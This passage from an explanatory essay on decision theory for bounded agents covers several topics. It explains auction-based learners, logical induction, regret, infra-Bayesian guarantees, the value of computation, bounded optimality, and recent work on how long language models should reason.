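C bids 0.5 every day and never wins. A wins until it can no longer afford to outbid B. Each later win leaves A with 0.5, and it then has to save about 0.3 from a shrinking allowance before it can win again. Its next wins are on days 9, 13, 18, 25 and 34, and it wins 21 times in the first 1,000 days. The agent takes $10 on the other 979 days. If a fourth rule took $10 and promised 0.99, A could never outbid it, and the agent would stop testing A.

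The agent doesn't overestimate on average in the long run, because no rule can bid more money than it has. All the money the rules lose through broken promises must come from their allowances, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. In the example, this limit is about 22.5 after 1,000 days, or about 0.02 a day, and the daily average goes to zero over time.

The agent also covers every rule. If a rule stopped winning, its allowances would eventually raise its wealth above 1, so it could bid everything it promised and would win the next time it promised more than every other rule. So a rule that the agent rejects infinitely often also wins infinitely often. At each rejection, the rule has less money than it promised, and therefore less than 1. Since the total of its allowances grows without limit, its total losses in tests must too.

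The auction can handle an infinite list of rules if it gives the ith rule an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. It can start running the rules one by one, so that only finitely many are active at any time. If a program can list the rules and each runs within a time proportional to some function g(t), the auction's running time is proportional to g(t) multiplied by a factor that must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as one likes. The algorithm for logical induction is far slower because it must search for a set of prices that balance, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid.

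A BRIA cannot run as fast as the rules it covers if it infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. If it could, those rules would include one that computes the agent's choice in each such round, recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. The agent would reject this rule infinitely often without ever testing it, which a BRIA cannot do.

### Why a rich bidder cannot keep the agent at $5

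In Garrabrant's market, a wealthy trader kept the agent from taking $10 by selling bets on taking it, which the market then called off. No rule can do this in the auction, because rules can't bet against each other. A rule that assigns the $10 a value of 0 can only bid 0 for taking it, which has no effect.

A rich rule could instead win every auction and take $5. To outbid B, it would have to pay more than 0.8 a day for a reward of 0.5, so it would lose at least 0.3 a day. If it started with $300, it could continue for about 1,000 days.

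Every BRIA that covers the rule "take $10 and promise 1" avoids the trap, whether or not an auction produced it. Testing this rule means taking $10, which pays the promised 1, so the rule's record is always zero. The agent can therefore reject the rule only finitely often, and from some day on it must estimate a reward of 1. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking $10 on almost every day.

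A BRIA that encounters a promise higher than its own estimate has to accept the promise or act on it. Traders with small budgets can show that a forecast is wrong without changing what anyone does. But Oesterheld told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that a decision rule can't be tested without following it. For example, someone who ignores a friend's advice to exercise more will never learn whether the advice was good.

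### What a BRIA earns

The argument about $10 works for any option with a guaranteed reward. Suppose that in each round t, some option gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the average reward of a BRIA covering all efficient rules is, in the limit, at least the average of Lₜ. The agent doesn't need a proof of the guarantee, because a rule that happens to promise the right amount is enough, even if the reward comes from a program that takes too long for the agent to run.

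In the simplified adversarial offer, a rule can recommend the safe option and promise 1/2. A BRIA must therefore average at least 1/2, and it takes the safe option in almost every round. It also does not keep losing money to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because buying neither box guarantees no loss. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to one-box.

A second theorem covers options whose rewards the agent can't predict. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. Under ordinary decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which soon becomes impossible. If nobody can predict such digits efficiently, the agent should take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above.

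Two kinds of rule are enough to make a BRIA learn this:

- One rule takes the sure payment and promises xₜ. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ.
- Others bet on the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. They earn about 1/2 on average in any infinite series of tests, so the agent's estimate can't stay below 0.49. Since there is such a rule for every promise below 1/2, the estimate must be at least 1/2 in the limit.

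The agent must therefore earn, on average, at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, it must average at least 0.6 a round. An agent that always bets or always takes the payment averages only 0.5, so the BRIA has to switch between betting and taking the payment.

In general, an option's rewards must have averages μₜ that an efficient program can compute, and must be pseudorandom to any method that runs within the agent's own time limit. Otherwise, the agent might test the rule mostly on rounds when the bet loses. When both conditions hold, the agent's average reward is at least the average of μₜ in the limit. The same holds with probability 1 for independent random rewards.

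### Regret when the other rewards are unseen

The usual standard for this kind of learning is low regret, measured here against the best of a set of advisers. Oesterheld compares it to playing chess with ten advisers, one of them a grandmaster. The player doesn't know which one, but should still learn to do at least as well as the grandmaster.

A player who sees only the result of the chosen action can estimate the rewards of the other actions by choosing at random and scaling up the rewards of rarely chosen actions. Decision markets scale up payments in a similar way. With k actions, N advisers and T rounds, the standard algorithm Exp4 keeps expected regret to about √(kT ln N). For two actions and ten advisers, that is about 215 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round.

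*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a learner must randomise to make its regret grow more slowly than T against an opponent that reacts to it. For example, a BRIA that takes the safe option in the simplified adversarial offer has a regret of 1/2 every round, because regret is calculated as if the risky option would have given a reward of 1.

But low regret doesn't mean that the agent randomises well. Suppose the predictor in the adversarial offer runs the agent's program with a coin of its own, and the agent takes the risky option with probability p. The risky option then pays 1 − p on average, so the agent's expected reward is

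(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. At that point the risky option yields 3/4 and the safe one 1/2, so an agent that minimises regret takes the risky option more often. It stops shifting towards the risky option at p = 1/2, where both options yield 1/2 and the agent therefore earns only 1/2.

Regret compares the agent's reward with what another action would have earned against the same prediction, ignoring how the prediction would change if the agent took that action more often. This is also why minimising regret led to a reward of 1/4 instead of 3/4 in the example about requiring randomness. In another version of that problem, both actions always give a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is now the probability of action 1. Every policy then has zero regret and meets the standard, even though always taking action 1 earns three times as much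 as never taking it. A BRIA learns to take action 1, because a rule that recommends it and estimates a reward of 3/4 is accurate whenever the agent follows it.

Researchers on regret have raised a similar objection. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that the usual measure of regret has no natural interpretation when an opponent adapts to the player. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed *policy regret*, which compares the player's reward with what another course of action would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against an opponent with unlimited memory, who could punish a single early move forever. They also show how to convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret if the opponent remembers only a fixed number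 of rounds.

### Almost anything can happen in games

Two players who minimise regret learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting pays more against any fixed move. BRIAs may learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* showing that two BRIAs can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than its *maximin* reward. A player's maximin reward is the most it can secure with a single fixed move, whatever the other player does. The theorem holds for any two sets of rules. Conversely, if the sets include the simplest fixed rules, neither BRIA can average less than its maximin reward in the limit.

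In the earlier game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can therefore guarantee at least 1 by defecting. The BRIAs can settle on mutual cooperation, but they can also settle on a pattern in which the second player always cooperates while the first defects 40% of the time. The first player then averages 2.4 and the second 1.2.

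The proof makes cooperation stable by placing tests in unfavourable rounds. Both agents estimate a reward of 1.5 and nearly always cooperate. In rare rounds that the rules can't predict, one agent tests the rules that promise more than 1.5 while the other defects. A rule that defects and promises 3 gets only 1, so the agent has good reason to reject it. But the agent also rejects a rule that cooperates and promises 2, because it gets 0 in its tests, even though cooperating gets 2 in nearly all other rounds.

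The criterion therefore allows an agent to reject a true promise after testing it only in bad conditions. This was impossible with the $10 option because the reward was the same every day. But when a reward depends on another player who knows about the tests, the criterion doesn't require the tests to be representative.

It is less clear what the auction does by itself. A BRIA that plays an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because both always make the same move. Oesterheld said on AXRP that rules can break this pattern by using a difference between the players, such as one pixel in what each sees, to decide when to defect. In his experiments with simple rules, the agents generally learned to defect. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise without careful adjustment of the two auctions.

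### The price of testing by acting

The agent tests a rule infinitely often if the rule keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, however badly the rule has done. These tests become rarer, but the auction can't end them, because a good rule may have failed at first through bad luck. If one of these rules recommends a disastrous action, the agent will take that action from time to time. The theory assumes a new decision each round, so it offers no protection against traps.

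The guarantees hold only in the limit, and getting close to it may take a very long time. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), the tenth rule on the list needs about 3 × 10³⁴ days to collect the 0.8 it would need to match rule B. If the allowance shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n, the tenth rule needs only about 1,700 days. But the rules can then waste far more on bad promises, up to about 0.08 a day on average over that period. Oesterheld described this as a balance between finding good rules soon and spending little time on nonsense.

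A BRIA is also short-sighted. It learns to take a blue box that gives a high reward today even if doing so lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 days. Oesterheld suggested that rules could bid for the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and be paid as the rewards arrive. But a rule with a good 100-day plan may lose the auction to a bad rule on day 50, so it has to bid less from the start.

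Letting rules buy whole plans creates other problems. Suppose a plan ends with a coin toss and pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails, for an average of 10. If other bidders can force a sale at the price the owner paid, one of them can wait for the toss and buy the plan only if it lands heads. The owner would then lose money on average if it paid more than 5, so it bids only 5, half of what the plan is worth. Without forced sales, a rule that starts with a lot of money could buy up decisions far into the future and keep better rules from making them.

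Finally, a good record of decisions doesn't give the agent coherent beliefs. Suppose we ask a BRIA each day for the highest price it would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. It would learn to answer 50 cents on almost every day, but it would also give every other answer infinitely often, including $1, because it has to test the rules that recommend them. A logical inductor's prices, by contrast, converge. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could require both good decisions and coherent beliefs. They conjecture that a logical inductor with some form of randomisation could be used to build a BRIA.

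### Guarantees from partly true models

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) combines a market in forecasts with a separate method of deciding, and obtains bounds that hold after a finite number of rounds. A model gives, for each action, a set of probability distributions over what might happen, and it is true as long as the environment always stays within that set. The agent therefore doesn't need a complete description of its environment. A household robot, for example, might predict its own movements precisely and people's behavior only roughly.

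An action's value under a model is the lowest expected reward that the model allows for it. The agent's regret against a true model M over T rounds is

T × (the highest value of any action under M) − (the agent's expected total reward).

Suppose a model specifies only that one lever pays at least 0.7 on average. The model is true if the lever always pays 0.8, or if an adversary varies the payment but keeps it above 0.7. In either case, an agent with low regret averages at least about 0.7. If several such models are true at once, the agent averages at least about the highest of their lower bounds.

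In the adversarial offer, a true model could be that the safe option gives a reward of 1/2 and the risky one may give anything from 0 to 1. To have low regret against this model, an agent needs an average reward of about 1/2. Regret is measured only against what the model guarantees, so it doesn't depend on the undefined reward for the option not taken.

The agent forms its beliefs by running a betting market like a logical inductor's. Each model has a bettor, and the market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true model profits when the forecasts fall outside what that model allows. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the agent's reward. This bettor is necessary because the model allows a forecast of 0.9 for the lever even if the lever's actual reward is only 0.8.

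With 1,000 models, the forecasts' total distance from any true model, on a standard measure, has a 99% chance of staying below about 12, however many rounds there are. The corresponding limit on total overestimation is about 4.7 × √T over T rounds, or about 0.05 a round when T is 10,000. But these limits apply only to actions the agent takes, so with the market alone, it would have the same blind spot as a logical-inductor agent.

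The second step handles this by looking for action probabilities that keep the agent's regret low under every model that the resulting observations would fail to distinguish from its forecasts. Appel and Kosoy measure how much regret must remain when forecasts are accurate to within ε. If this amount shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and forecast errors grow slowly enough, total regret grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can limit the growth of regret to a power of T with an exponent below 1.

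The announcement of this work, *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, presents it as a close link between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction. But it says a fuller account of logical uncertainty needs a theory of how an agent thinks about its own thinking. The bounds aren't tight, and Appel and Kosoy don't try to make the algorithm efficient. A true model's guarantee must also hold in every round, whatever happened before, which rules out traps that last from one round to the next.

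Relying on guarantees can also make an agent too cautious. Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent two levers. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change the probabilities every round. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an expected payout of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if the first had paid more every time.

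In another experiment, the better of two levers carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some worlds. When 99% of the worlds were risky, the cautious agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that had put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of about 610, while one with the correct prior did exactly as well as the cautious agent. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the cautious agent had a median regret of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

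## Choosing what to compute

A logical-inductor agent takes its information as it arrives. Each day the deductive process adds proofs and observations, the prices change and the agent acts. A real agent must also decide which calculations to run before it acts, and when to stop. A BRIA tests only rules that run within a time limit, but it doesn't penalize a rule for the time it uses within that limit.

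Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". They would like to ask a reasoner one question, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), and have it concentrate on sentences relevant to the answer, but their algorithm has no obvious mechanism for this.

### The right answer after the deadline

The logical induction criterion tests prices against a deductive process, and whoever designs that process chooses what it proves first. Suppose an agent must decide on day 1,000 whether to build a dam, and a long calculation would show that the design is strong enough. One deductive process might finish this calculation on day 10, while another proves other theorems first and finishes it on day 1,000,000. Logical inductors exist for both, and the criterion doesn't rank one process above the other.

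An inductor can also take a long time to price a sentence correctly after its proof appears. Suppose inductors A and B both use the faster process. From day 10, A prices "the design is strong enough" at 99 cents. B's prices match A's, except that B keeps this sentence at 50 cents until day 1,000,000. The two differ on only finitely many days, so if A meets the criterion, B does too. A trader who buys one share a day from B makes about $500,000 before the price is corrected. This doesn't count as exploitation because the profit is finite, but on day 1,000 B's price is no more informative about the dam than a coin toss to an agent using it.

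Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by turning any trader that exploits one set of prices into a trader that exploits the other. The new trader copies the old one's trades by using the old trader's prices as input on the altered days. The two traders' total gains then differ by at most a fixed amount, so if one grows without limit, so does the other.

The agent can't always work out how long to wait, because no program can compute that for every theorem. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, add that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task. An agent with a deadline therefore needs another way to decide which calculations are worth running.

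### What a calculation is worth

The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in 1967, in a passage quoted at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991). Under expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of pi should first compute the digit, even if this costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

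The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a calculation as an action that carries a penalty and changes only the agent's beliefs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*. It is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from running the calculation and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalties for all the calculations run. Stopping has a value of zero, so when no calculation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best.

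Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a certain digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. The price of "the digit is even" is 0.5, so without computing anything the agent takes the 0.6. If it computes the digit first, it takes the bet when the digit is even and the sure payment when it is odd, for an expected result of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The calculation improves the expected result by 0.2, so it is worth running if it costs less than 0.2. If the price is p instead of 0.5, the improvement is 0.4p when p is below 0.6, and 0.6 × (1 − p) when p is above 0.6. The improvement is greatest, at 0.24, when p = 0.6 and the two options look equally good. It falls to 0.006 at p = 0.99.

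Suppose the agent faces a new bet like this every day, and no efficient trader can predict the digits. The inductor's price before the calculation approaches 0.5. For 0.05 a day, the agent can rent a faster machine that computes the digit in time. An agent that never rents the machine averages 0.6 a day, and one that always rents it averages 0.75. No trader can exploit either agent's beliefs, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the agent should rent.

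### Why thinking helps if it changes nothing on average

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit, a logical inductor's price for a sentence equals the price it expects to give that sentence later. If the expected later price were higher, the current price would already have risen. An agent may still expect to gain by thinking for longer.

In the example, computing the digit moves the price from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and the average of these is still 0.5. The agent gains because it chooses after the price has moved. It takes the bet if the price rises to 1 and the sure 0.6 if the price falls to 0.

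A less conclusive calculation might move the price to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The agent would then expect (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, an improvement of 0.1. A calculation that could only move the price to 0.55 or 0.45 would be worth nothing, because the agent would take the sure payment either way.

I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind for evidence in 1967. Suppose an agent can look at some free evidence e before choosing an action a with utility U. If it updates its beliefs in the standard way, then

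average over e of [the highest E(U | a, e)] ≥ the highest E(U | a).

The agent never expects to lose by looking at the evidence, because it could ignore what it saw and do what it would have done otherwise. It expects to gain if the evidence might change its choice. The theorem assumes that looking doesn't affect the payoffs. That assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, where information can hurt the agent because the predictor pays according to how the agent would use it.

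Good's theorem doesn't directly cover calculations. An ideal Bayesian already knows every digit of pi, so it gains nothing by computing one. For a bounded agent, researchers usually treat the result of a calculation as if it were the result of a random experiment. Russell and Wefald admitted in 1991 that this approach had only a heuristic basis, because nobody had satisfactory axioms for agents with limited computing power. Critch and Krueger, who quote this admission, still knew of no such axioms in 2020.

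Logical induction provides part of the missing justification. Let X be what the bet pays and q the price the inductor will give it on some later day. Suppose the agent plans to put a fraction w of its stake on the bet and the rest on the sure payment, where w is 0 if q is at most 0.6 and rises continuously to 1 as q increases. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit, the inductor's expectation today of w × X equals its expectation of w × q. The agent therefore expects its plan to bring

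0.6 + E[w × (q − 0.6)].

The second term can't be negative, because w is zero whenever q is below 0.6. So the agent expects to do at least as well by waiting for the later price as by taking the 0.6 now.

The fraction has to vary continuously because of sentences about the inductor's future prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5, the inductor can rightly expect to misprice it later. The result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has correctly valued any one calculation before a deadline.

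### Calculations that pay off only together

An agent that judges each calculation by its immediate effect can stop computing too soon. Suppose the bet pays 1 if two remote digits of pi are both even or both odd, and each digit costs 0.02 to compute. After learning one digit, the agent still gives the bet a 50% chance, so the first calculation looks like a waste. But computing both digits improves the expected result by 0.2 for a cost of 0.04. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) makes the general point that the value of a computation depends partly on the later computations it makes possible.

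Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, therefore treat thinking as a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the action that now looks best. Its aim is to maximise

E[utility of the final choice − c × number of computations].

They apply this to programs that evaluate an action by simulating it many times. Suppose action 1 has a known 70% chance of success and action 2 has an unknown chance, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely at first. After s successful simulations and f failures, action 2's estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

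One success raises this estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%, so an agent that assumes each simulation will be its last never runs one. But a second success would raise the estimate to 3/4. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005, the agent can run a second one only if the first succeeds. There is a 1/3 chance that both succeed, which improves the result by 0.05. On average, the plan therefore gains about 0.017 and loses 0.0075 to running simulations.

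Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the best policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. In their tests with 25 actions, the rule's performance stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because the rule quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

They also limit how much an agent should think. On average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the first example, knowing the digit was worth 0.2, so if c is 0.01 per step, the agent should plan on at most 20 steps on average. When the agent compares one unknown action with a known success rate λ, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ at 70% and c at 0.005, the limit is 39 simulations.

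Some problems have no such maximum. Suppose action 1 succeeds half the time, and action 2 succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. If each simulation of action 2 reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but whenever successes and failures are equal, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be equal again two simulations later. The agent could still be undecided after 34 simulations, which would have reduced its utility by 0.17, although choosing the better action instead of the worse one gains only 1/6. It should still continue, because stopping would not recover the lost utility.

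The agent also cannot give each computation a fixed score and start with the highest, because the value of a computation depends on what other actions are available. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Finding out the value of either uncertain action subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. If the third action is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first action first, which gives an expected result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third action is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first.

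Finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a moderate amount of reasoning about what to compute can still be better than none or the full calculation. One approximation by Hay and colleagues looks many computations ahead but considers only computations about a single action. In their tests with 25 actions, it did better than every other method. They also modified a program that plays Go on a small board. The modified program chose simulations for its next move by an upper bound on their value and stopped simulating when the bound fell below a set threshold. It won up to 64% of its games against the standard method.

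Simulating an action doesn't carry the risks of trying it. A simulation takes about the same amount of computation whether the action is excellent or fatal, and Hay and colleagues criticise the usual exploration methods for simulating unpromising actions too rarely. But a simulation shows only what the agent's model implies. If the model wrongly predicts that taking $10 gives nothing, running it a thousand times won't correct the error.

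### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. Suppose the agent in the first example would lose either 0.1 or 0.4 by computing the digit, and thinks the two are equally likely. The average loss is 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 it would gain from knowing the digit, so it shouldn't compute the digit. But suppose it could find out the loss first by giving up 0.02. Half the time it would learn that the loss is 0.1, compute the digit, and come out 0.1 ahead, so it would expect to gain 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. To know this, it has to do another calculation, and it could ask whether that one is worth doing too.

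This regress is a long-standing objection to theories of bounded rationality. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls it one of the best-known paradoxes in the field. If a problem is too hard for an agent to find the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that the agent can find the best procedure for choosing an action.

Lipman considers someone who can have either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. The person knows the definition of f but not the value of f(1). They can choose now, compute f(1), or look for an easier approximation. If they don't know which method would work, they can buy a book of algorithms, but they may be unsure whether it is worth buying.

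For any set of options O, let F(O) be the set of procedures for choosing among them, including simply picking one. Starting with the available actions A, the regress is the sequence A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on. Lipman looks for a set that already contains every way of deciding among its own members, so that

F(O) = O.

Lipman proves that repeating the step always produces such a set if the sequence continues beyond all the whole numbers. Repeating it any finite number of times, or even once for every whole number, isn't generally enough.

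With such a set, an economist can consistently assume that a person with limited rationality chooses the option that seems best to them, which may be to think more. But the economist, not the person, works through the infinite sequence, and Lipman allows the person's perceptions to be completely wrong. The result makes the theory consistent but doesn't give an agent a way to choose its calculations well.

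### Choosing a program instead of a calculation

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating the agent's whole program. They reject the weaker goal of a program that eventually finds the right action, because a chess program could meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. They also reject the goal of finding the best sequence of calculations for each decision, because finding that sequence is often harder than the original problem.

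A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. For a machine M and an environment E, it is the program l with the highest value of

V(l, M, E),

the utility the agent gets when M runs l in E. Time matters automatically, because a program that answers after the deadline gets the result of having answered late. The program doesn't have to justify each calculation while it runs. A simple rule such as "look six moves ahead, then move" may be best, because a program that reasoned about how far to look would have less time to choose a move.

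Choosing programs instead of actions can also change what is rational in a game. If players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players who must choose programs with limited memory. If the number of states allowed per program grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate.

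Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Because exact optimality is hard to achieve, they also define a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program on the original machine. Some programs meet this standard whatever the time limits, so designers can use them as parts of larger systems. However, because the constant factor can be any size, a program that meets the standard may still miss a particular deadline on the original machine.

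A designer also has limited time to search for a program, so the regress does not disappear completely. But the designer can do most of this work before the deadline, and one program can make many decisions. The designer must know what environment to expect, since the best program for sorting mail may be useless elsewhere.

Developers of language models similarly train models to decide how long to reason. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) notes that some models write over 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to answer "What is 2 + 3?" *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) based a training reward directly on the value of computation, and *MetaCtrl* (2026) applies the same principle during reasoning, continuing only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra computation. Other methods train models to match their effort to the problem without calculating this value. *Just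 Enough Thinking* penalises length most heavily on easy problems, and its model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, compared with 50% for models trained with a fixed length. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet trained a small model to start by choosing between no, brief and long reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. On easier school problems it used 76% fewer tokens. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested agents that explicitly reason about what work to do next. They did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

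A bounded-optimal program doesn't need unexploitable beliefs. The best program for a mail-sorting machine might give every digit of pi a 50% chance of being a 7 and never correct those beliefs, because correcting them wouldn't help it sort more mail. A trader could make unlimited gains from those beliefs. By contrast, no trader can exploit Inductor B, but it can't help the agent decide about the dam in time.

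Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an agent might combine the two approaches. A program that manages limited computing power could use a partly trained logical inductor to identify which facts are likely to bear on its question. Sometimes it might decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its time. Garrabrant and colleagues call these ideas purely speculative.
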